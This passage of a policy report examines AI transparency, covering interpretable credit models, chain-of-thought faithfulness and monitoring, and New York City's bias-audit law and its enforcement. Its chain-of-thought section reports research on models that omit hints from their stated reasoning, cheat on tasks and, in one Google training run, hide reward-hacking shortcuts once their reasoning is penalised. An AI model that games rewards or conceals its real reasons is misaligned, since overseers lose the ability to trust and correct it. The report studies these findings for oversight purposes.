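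In a second exercise, where the regulator worried about recessions, the benefits of the targeted audit were less evenly shared. The audit gave the regulator better predictions for a recession than any simple model did. But Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender cares four times as much about good times as about recessions. With their published errors weighted accordingly, the lender's error is 0.131 under the targeted audit, which is worse than the 0.123 it gets with a simple model of its own choice but better than the 0.142 it gets with the simple model the regulator would impose.

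Letting the regulator choose the summary also stops the lender from picking a convenient one, which was Bordt and colleagues' main worry about explanations. They would probably add that a regulator with this much access could measure the approval gap directly.

The comparison puts interpretable models at a disadvantage, though, because it uses a linear formula with five variables, which Rudin would consider too simple. A good additive model would probably have come closer to the accuracy of the boosted trees. How much closer is unknown, both for these data and for most of the systems that regulators worry about. Rudin has proposed two rules, neither of which is in the AI Act, that would make someone find out. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box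 to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The weaker rule looks like the better starting point because it would produce the missing numbers without banning anything. But a developer that wanted to sell a black box could try one poor alternative and report that it failed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, two methods were usually best, the Explainable Boosting Machine and one that searches for a short mathematical formula. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of the data didn't predict which would do best. An honest report on a credit-scoring system would therefore have to cover several methods. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep developers honest, but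 critics would need the data to show that a better interpretable model exists, and banks rarely publish their lending records.

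## Can a language model explain itself to its overseers?

A loan officer can inspect an additive model's curves, but the model can't read an applicant's bank statements or a letter explaining a missed payment. A language model can read both and give reasons for its recommendation in ordinary English. If the officer asks why it recommended a rejection, she gets a fluent paragraph about irregular income and rising debts. Had it recommended approval, she would probably have got an equally fluent paragraph about steady repayments. She can therefore learn little from the quality of the paragraph about how the model reached its recommendation.

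Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. A person can read this text, and another model can check far more of it than any human overseer could.

### Reasons before and after the answer

When the officer asks for a reason afterwards, the model writes new text that fits the file and the answer. This post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful. The model writes its reasoning, also called chain of thought, before the answer. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can influence it, as rough working on paper influences a sum.

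Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why language models must sometimes write out their reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they write. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text, so a long enough chain of steps must pass through the written reasoning. People can usually follow this reasoning because the model learned to write from human language.

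On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and the text may have little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A recommendation on a short loan file may well be an easy task. A loan officer could then read a page weighing income against debts when the recommendation was in effect fixed before the first line.

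### The hint test

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers give the model a hint toward an answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having changed the answer and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

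$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known version of this test in 2025. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young's own rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% overall. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The type of hint mattered a great deal, as the table shows. (The middle column follows from Young's counts.)

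| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 54% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 26% | 69.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |

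A bank should worry most about the professor's row. If the loan officer types that the applicant looks sound to her and the model then recommends approval, its reasoning might list only facts from the file and leave out her remark. She would think she had a second opinion, even though the recommendation was partly based on her own.

Young's higher rates don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

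The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. For the rates above, a language model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the first method, with 68.3%, and first under the second, with 98.9%. If a regulator required a rate of 90%, whether this model passed would depend on the method used.

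Some of the apparent dishonesty may also be noise. In a sixth version, Young added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and about 3% of answers switched to it. If a similar share would have switched without the hint in the other versions, more than a quarter of the switches in the last row of the table were not caused by the hint, so the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

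### What the hint test leaves out

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a low disclosure rate is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate doesn't prove that the rest of the stated reasoning affected the answer, or that the model mentioned everything that did. For example, a loan model that always mentioned a loan officer's remark could still omit the effect of the applicant's postcode on its decision.

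The title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization* (2025) states the opposite objection. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option it had dismissed and find real arguments for it. The reasoning would then omit the hint, but the arguments in it might still have determined the answer. This is a fair point about what "faithful" means, but it wouldn't help an overseer who needed to know about the hint.

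Another test is to remove or reword a reasoning step that looks essential and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably didn't rely on that step. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without any planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which leading models could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and give reasoning for each answer.

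Young also found a gap between the reasoning and the final answer. By a rough count of keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. These figures are weak evidence for Young's inference that models systematically suppress the information, because the questions asked for exactly one option and a single-letter answer has no room to mention the hint. The gap still matters for transparency obligations, because a rejected applicant would normally get a letter based on the model's answer and would miss anything that appeared only in the reasoning.

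### Useful but fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accept that written reasoning is incomplete but argue that it is still valuable. An overseer can catch misconduct without a full account of how the model works, as long as the reasoning reveals the misconduct often enough. Models that cheated on a task or followed a malicious instruction on a website have often written that they were doing so. Reading the reasoning has also exposed faulty tests, for example by showing that a model had recognised it was being evaluated.

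This argument is strongest for harmful acts that take a lot of planning, since the model has to write out the plan in its reasoning. It is weaker for a biased loan recommendation, which takes no planning. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

They call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers train and build models. Much current training rewards only correct results, so the reasoning need not stay readable. Developers might also reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, or adopt designs that do more of the reasoning without text. The paper recommends that developers measure how well overseers can monitor models through their reasoning, publish the results in system cards (public reports on new models) and consider them before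 release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends common standards for these measurements in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

The news since then has been mostly bad. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models have trouble shaping their reasoning at will, which is reassuring because it makes it harder for them to produce misleading reasoning. But by September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors had asked developers to report such changes.

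In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues found that better base models and some design changes improve reasoning without written text, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase models' control over what they write. They call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the institute's own tests of unreleased models.

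Developers may be able to slow this decline. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that ordinary training shapes a model's reasoning to produce a good output, and that it is largely luck whether the reasoning also informs a reader. They rewarded models for reasoning that made the output easier to predict. In one experiment, they first trained a model to reason more briefly, which saves money but leaves out steps. Training with the reward then recovered 56% of the lost readability and completeness on a set of science questions, while keeping 80% of the savings. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%.

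### Penalising the reasoning

Training that punishes a model for what it writes can lead it to stop mentioning the shortcuts it takes. A shortcut is a way to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

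According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% is a fall in how often words related to cheating appeared, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement while cheating increased and unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

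The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A law could create the same kind of penalty. Suppose a bank has to hand over its model's reasoning, and it includes a remark that the applicant is 62 and may soon retire. She sues for age discrimination and wins, and the bank asks its supplier to prevent a repeat. The supplier could try to stop age from affecting the recommendations, but it would be easier to train the model until such remarks no longer appear. The reasoning would then mention only debts and income, though age might matter as much as before. The next applicant could not use the reasoning as evidence of discrimination, and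 the loan officer might also trust the model more, as people in the experiment on professors and teachers did when the highlighted words looked legitimate.

Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that if developers let users see the reasoning so that users can report problems, legal and reputational risks could push developers to make it "look safe". They don't recommend for or against showing it. Keeping the raw reasoning for monitors and giving applicants a separate, polished explanation would reduce the pressure. It wouldn't remove it, because the same network produces both texts, and training it to write explanations that look good can also change the reasoning.

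No law has yet been shown to have this effect, and a lawsuit is a much weaker and slower signal than a penalty applied thousands of times in training. Korbak and colleagues think supervising the reasoning could also teach models to reason more safely. Still, the risk gives legislators grounds to penalise what a system does, or stated reasons that turn out to be false, and to be wary of penalising reasons for how they look. The American rule requiring a lender's stated reasons to be accurate is better on this point than one requiring them to be acceptable.

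A regulator could adapt the hint test to check whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate. She could run 1,000 loan files through the model twice, changing only the applicant's age. If the recommendation changed in 40 files and the reasoning mentioned age in only 5 of those, she would know that age affected the recommendations and that the reasoning usually omitted it. The test covers only influences that someone thinks to vary, and even age is hard to isolate in free text, because details such as a mention of grandchildren can suggest how old the applicant is.

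### What people read when they oversee agents

All this assumes that somebody reads the reasoning. Software developers are among the first people to oversee language models all day, because many now give programming tasks to agents that plan the work, write the code and run it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee these agents.

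The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it, often splitting a large job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. One said of the steps between request and result, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had noticed that the agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps one time in ten, and that it sounded so confident that it was impossible to tell when it was wrong.

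Afterwards, the developers looked at the changed code, the test results and the agent's summary of its work. They looked more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The volume of code made thorough review hard, and the developers had to reread the code after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

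To cope, the developers relied on four rules of thumb. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They took passing tests to mean that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and explanations, assuming they would notice any serious problems. And they trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work, as did a developer who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. One developer took agreement between two different agents as a sign that both were right.

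Dhanorkar and colleagues call these necessary adaptations, not lazy shortcuts, which seems fair given the volume of work. But the interviews can't show how many mistakes people missed. The rule about tests looks dangerous because, in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers also missed most of the planted mistakes that passed the tests. The rule about plans depends on the same faithfulness that the hint test gives reason to doubt. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work removes oversight where the person is least able to notice a problem, and two agents may agree because they learned the same mistake.

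The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had little reason to watch them work. Agents now work for much longer at a time, which makes watching them more useful but more tedious. If experts with a professional interest in the code don't read the agent's reasoning, a loan officer with six minutes for each file won't read a model's reasoning either.

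The reader is therefore usually another model. The AI Security Institute says that one AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning, and a person might then look only at what the reviewing agent flags. This solves the problem of volume, but the human overseer now depends on the first model to write down what matters and on the second to recognise it. Young's two judges show how far automatic readers can disagree about the same text.

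### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also study the numbers that a network computes as it works, rather than the text it writes. One common tool is a probe, a small formula trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. To detect whether a hint influenced an answer, researchers train a probe to distinguish cases in which a hint changed the answer from cases in which it did not.

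In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether probes of a model's internal activity could predict its use of a hint better than a language model that read all of its written reasoning. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as the language model, and probes applied afterwards did better. The internal activity therefore contains information about the model's reasons that the text may leave out, and some of that information is present before the model starts writing.

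However, a probe detects only what it was built to detect. The bank could build one for the influence of the officer's remarks, but it would reveal nothing about postcodes. Building a probe also requires examples with known answers, which are easy to make with planted hints but hard to get for the real reasons behind a loan recommendation. Tools meant to explain behaviour more generally have done less well. *Would this change your answer?* used experiments to check explanations of language models' behaviour and found no improvement when the explainer was given interpretability tools. Korbak and colleagues think such methods need further breakthroughs before people can rely on them to oversee agents.

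A probe outputs a number, such as a 90% chance that a hint changed the answer. The loan officer would need to know how often that number is wrong before she could act on it. She may never see such a number, because reading internal activity requires access to the network, which the developer has but a bank that rents the model over the internet usually does not.

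## Do organisations obey disclosure rules, and what do they disclose?

A bank that rents a language model has to rely on what the developer tells it, and a rejected applicant or a journalist has to rely on what the bank and the developer disclose. Disclosure rules can't help anyone oversee the system if organisations ignore them or publish useless information. Most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, but New York City has had a narrower law on hiring software since 2023, and researchers and government auditors have examined in detail how employers responded.

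### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that screens or scores people for jobs and promotions. Employers may not use such a tool without a recent bias audit, public information about that audit and notice to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that an independent auditor must test the tool every year, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

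The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

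American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face action under discrimination law, which other agencies enforce.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 6 / 14, or about 0.43. The audit would be correct and the employer would have followed the law, but the published ratio would not show this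 large gap.

### How many employers publish

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large check, made a few months after enforcement began. The study had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job applicant might. It found 18 employers with a bias audit, 13 with a notice and only 11 with both, counting two audits that employers pointed out afterwards. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

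The true rate of publication could be higher or lower. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. They may also have missed audits on large websites, since employers put them anywhere from the page footer to the careers FAQ. But the researchers drew their sample partly from employers they already knew had published audits, which would make publication look more common than it is.

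A low disclosure rate doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers buy the same product, one that gives its score more weight than the interview needs an audit, but one that weighs them equally doesn't. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score.

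Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use software of the kind the law covers, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. (One of the other three had refrained from using its tools for New York jobs.) Another employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its software.

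Gerchick and colleagues ran a much longer search, in which six researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, roughly ten, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. Not all of that software ranks or rejects people, so comparing the two percentages exaggerates the shortfall, but it is hard to believe that only ten of America's 500 largest companies use a covered tool in New York.

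Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that ignores the law risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the employer sees a 1% chance of the full annual fine, its expected cost is $5,475. But publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim that could cost far more. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also describe an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software.

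Legislators could partly remedy this by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses covered software. Some already announce that they don't. Regulators could punish a false statement more easily than silence, and they would know which employers to question. But employers could still argue about how much weight they give a score, so legislators would probably also have to define the software by what it does.

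### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues put all 116 audits into one dataset, which nobody had done before, and found that many lacked basic information.

| What the researchers found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date on which the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No indication of which job the tool was for | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
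| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The law requires the date in the first row, but it doesn't require employers to name the job. Ratios above 1 should be impossible, since the law requires auditors to compare every group with the most successful one. They appeared mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The last row is some evidence against the idea that employers publish only flattering results. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in their smaller collection, and suspected that employers were withholding the bad ones. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. Still, about half of the audits in the larger collection included a low ratio, which a lawyer might have advised against publishing.

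A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially when a group is small. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants whatever their race, and one group has only 20 members. By chance alone, the tool will select seven or fewer of them about 13% of the time, which puts the group's ratio below 0.8. American guidance therefore also takes statistical significance into account. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

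#### Missing applicants

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Several employers reported more applicants with missing information than with complete information. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range in which a group's true selection rate must lie if all the missing applicants belonged to that group:

$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}} + x} \;\le\; SR_a \;\le\; \frac{a_{\text{sel}} + x}{a_{\text{app}} + x}$$

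Here *a*<sub>app</sub> is the number of known applicants from group *a*, *a*<sub>sel</sub> is how many of them the tool selected, and *x* is the number of applicants with missing information. The left side is the case where the tool rejected all of these applicants with missing information, and the right side is the case where it selected them all.

If 50 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex, the published ratio would still be 0.80. The table shows what the ratio might have been if their sex had been known, always with the women's rate divided by the men's.

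| The 50 missing applicants | Men's rate | Women's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 50% | 26.7% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
| 25 men (15 selected), 25 women (8 selected) | 52% | 38.4% | 0.74 |

The middle rows are extreme, but the last is plausible, and in that case the tool goes from barely meeting the four-fifths rule to failing it.

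When Gerchick and colleagues applied the extreme assumption to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Some of these ratios were already below 0.8. This range is so wide that many of the audits can't establish whether a tool's ratios are below 0.8. Auditors could narrow it a little by publishing the selection rate of the missing applicants, which they can calculate but the law doesn't require.

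#### Other people's data

The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different jobs. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share results from the same analyses. Legal pooling may explain the overlap, but a JetBlue applicant who read the company's audit couldn't tell how much of it was about JetBlue.

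*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling results across employers can hide. It uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, so it isn't a study of Local Law 144 audits. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screened candidates through online games. Across all the applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Pymetrics's own researchers had earlier reported similarly reassuring results.

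Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as American discrimination guidelines require. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants did relatively well in other jobs, which offset these gaps in the pooled figure. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, so these results have the same weakness as the bias audits. They are still strong evidence that a regulator should ask for results by job.

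An auditor who has too little real data may use "test data" instead, and the law hardly restricts what counts as test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. In another, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Random scores tend to show no bias whether or not the tool is biased, so an audit that uses them doesn't test the tool.

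Some companies nonetheless described their results in sweeping terms. One report based only on test data marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Readers who see only the grade may be more confident in a tool than those who have read nothing about it.

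#### Audits that disappear

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the researchers had to save their own copies. Employers and auditors often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023. Without version numbers, they usually couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from a change in the software or in the applicants.

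This problem would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator in a standard, machine-readable format, that the regulator publish them all in one place, and that old audits stay available. They also want employers to register a valid audit before using a tool. A central collection would have saved the researchers most of their hundreds of hours, and it would let a regulator list the employers whose audits had expired. Making the audits more informative would require separate changes to the rules on missing data, pooling and test data.

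### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits, including the HireVue audits with matching results. According to DLA Piper, the department had an official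 workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

The 17 cases are potential violations, and the department might have rejected some of them on closer inspection. But the sample was favourable, because the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, made by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These employers had at least tried to comply, and the review did not cover those that published nothing.

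The department relied mainly on complaints but received hardly any, only two in the whole period according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test the system, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Better call handling alone would not have solved this. If both complaints came by phone and the city lost three quarters of such calls, only about eight people tried to complain in two years. The city relied on applicants to report violations, but they had the least information about them. Most probably don't know they can complain, and a rejected applicant can't see whether software ranked her, how much weight the employer gave its score, or whether an auditor had tested the software.

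In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's head at the time told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence", had received no new resources for the task, and had not received many complaints. In its response to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had scarcely looked, and the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

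Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more technical help and closer checks on the annual audits. But it declined to research why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

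Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 may be about to change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department enforcing the law has more money, more staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. This suggests that the prospect of enforcement can prompt employers to find out what software they use, which is a benefit in itself. As of mid-November 2026, however, no fine under the law appears to have become public.

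New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. If the study has access to employers' records, it could show how many employers use covered tools without an audit, which outside researchers couldn't determine.

### What other states copied

Other American legislators have kept the duty to notify people but left out the bias audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two such laws, one of them in Illinois. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and it bans uses that have a discriminatory effect. The state left the timing and content of the notice to later rules, and in June 2026 it postponed those rules. Employers must therefore give notice without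 official guidance on what it must contain.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires a more detailed notice. The notice must give the tool's name and purpose, the kind of decision, the personal data the tool uses and the source of those data. But the law doesn't require anybody to test the tool, and legislators dropped an earlier requirement to tell people the main reasons for a decision against them. A candidate might therefore learn which product ranked her but have no evidence about whether it treats people like her fairly.

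Connecticut gives employers a reason to test voluntarily, because courts hearing discrimination claims may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This partly reverses the incentive in New York, where an audit mainly creates evidence against the employer that publishes it. Connecticut's rule might lead to more testing, though employers would presumably show courts the tests that came out well.

The law applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. That covers more cases than New York's definition, under which the output usually has to outweigh all other factors. But the employer is still the first to judge how much a score mattered, so an outsider who sees no notice will face much the same uncertainty as in New York.

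### Registers of government algorithms

Governments can require disclosure from their own agencies more easily than from private companies, since they don't need to inspect or sue anyone to find out what software their agencies have bought. New York City's Local Law 35 requires the city to report every year on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. If such a report were complete, a journalist could look up whether the police or the child welfare service used a particular system, and then ask how well it worked.

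The register is incomplete. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports on State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's follow-up to a 2023 audit. The original audit examined agencies including the police, education and buildings departments, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. By April 2026 the city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of some tools. But it had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, and it still had no full inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

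City officials replied that their report of March 2026 had listed a record number of tools. That number doesn't show how complete the report is unless one also knows how many tools the agencies use. For example, a hypothetical city might list 60 tools one year and 75 the next. The second list would be nearly complete if its agencies used 80 tools, but would cover only a quarter of them if they used 300. In the latter case, coverage may even have fallen, if the agencies bought tools faster than they reported them. Because agencies report their own tools, no one can tell from the register what they left out. National registers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands also depend on public bodies to describe their own systems, so a count of their entries has the same limitation.

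Agencies may leave tools out without meaning to hide them. New York State is building a separate inventory, and an expert quoted by News From The States warned that, without more guidance, agencies "could reach different conclusions" about which systems they must report. In June the state narrowed the duty from "state entities" to "state agencies", without saying whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subway, still had to report. An official could also reasonably decide either to report or to omit an AI feature in an ordinary office program. New York's employers have similar freedom under Local Law 144, but agencies have less reason to fear being sued for reporting too much.

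An independent auditor could estimate how many AI tools an agency's register omits by drawing a random sample of the agency's software contracts, asking what each product does, and checking how many of the AI tools are registered. If only 12 of 40 were, the register would probably be missing most of the AI the agency used. This would take far less work than a full inventory, and the auditor wouldn't have to depend on the agency to recognise AI.

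New York City is planning an office that could do such work. Under laws that the council passed in 2025, a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is to analyse the tools that agencies use, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was supposed to open by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

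## Do disclosure rules change how AI systems are built?

A disclosure that comes too late to help one applicant might still lead to improvements in the software used to assess later applicants. But the company that builds the software needs a reason to let its staff make those changes.

### Two routes from disclosure to design

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, gives the standard account of how outsiders can give an organisation a reason to change. It examines "targeted transparency", laws that make organisations publish particular facts in order to reduce a particular problem. Such a law works when people act differently after reading the facts, and the organisation notices and improves its product to win them back. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows suit this well because passers-by see the grade while choosing where to eat, understand it, and can go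 to another restaurant, and the owner can see that customers are staying away.

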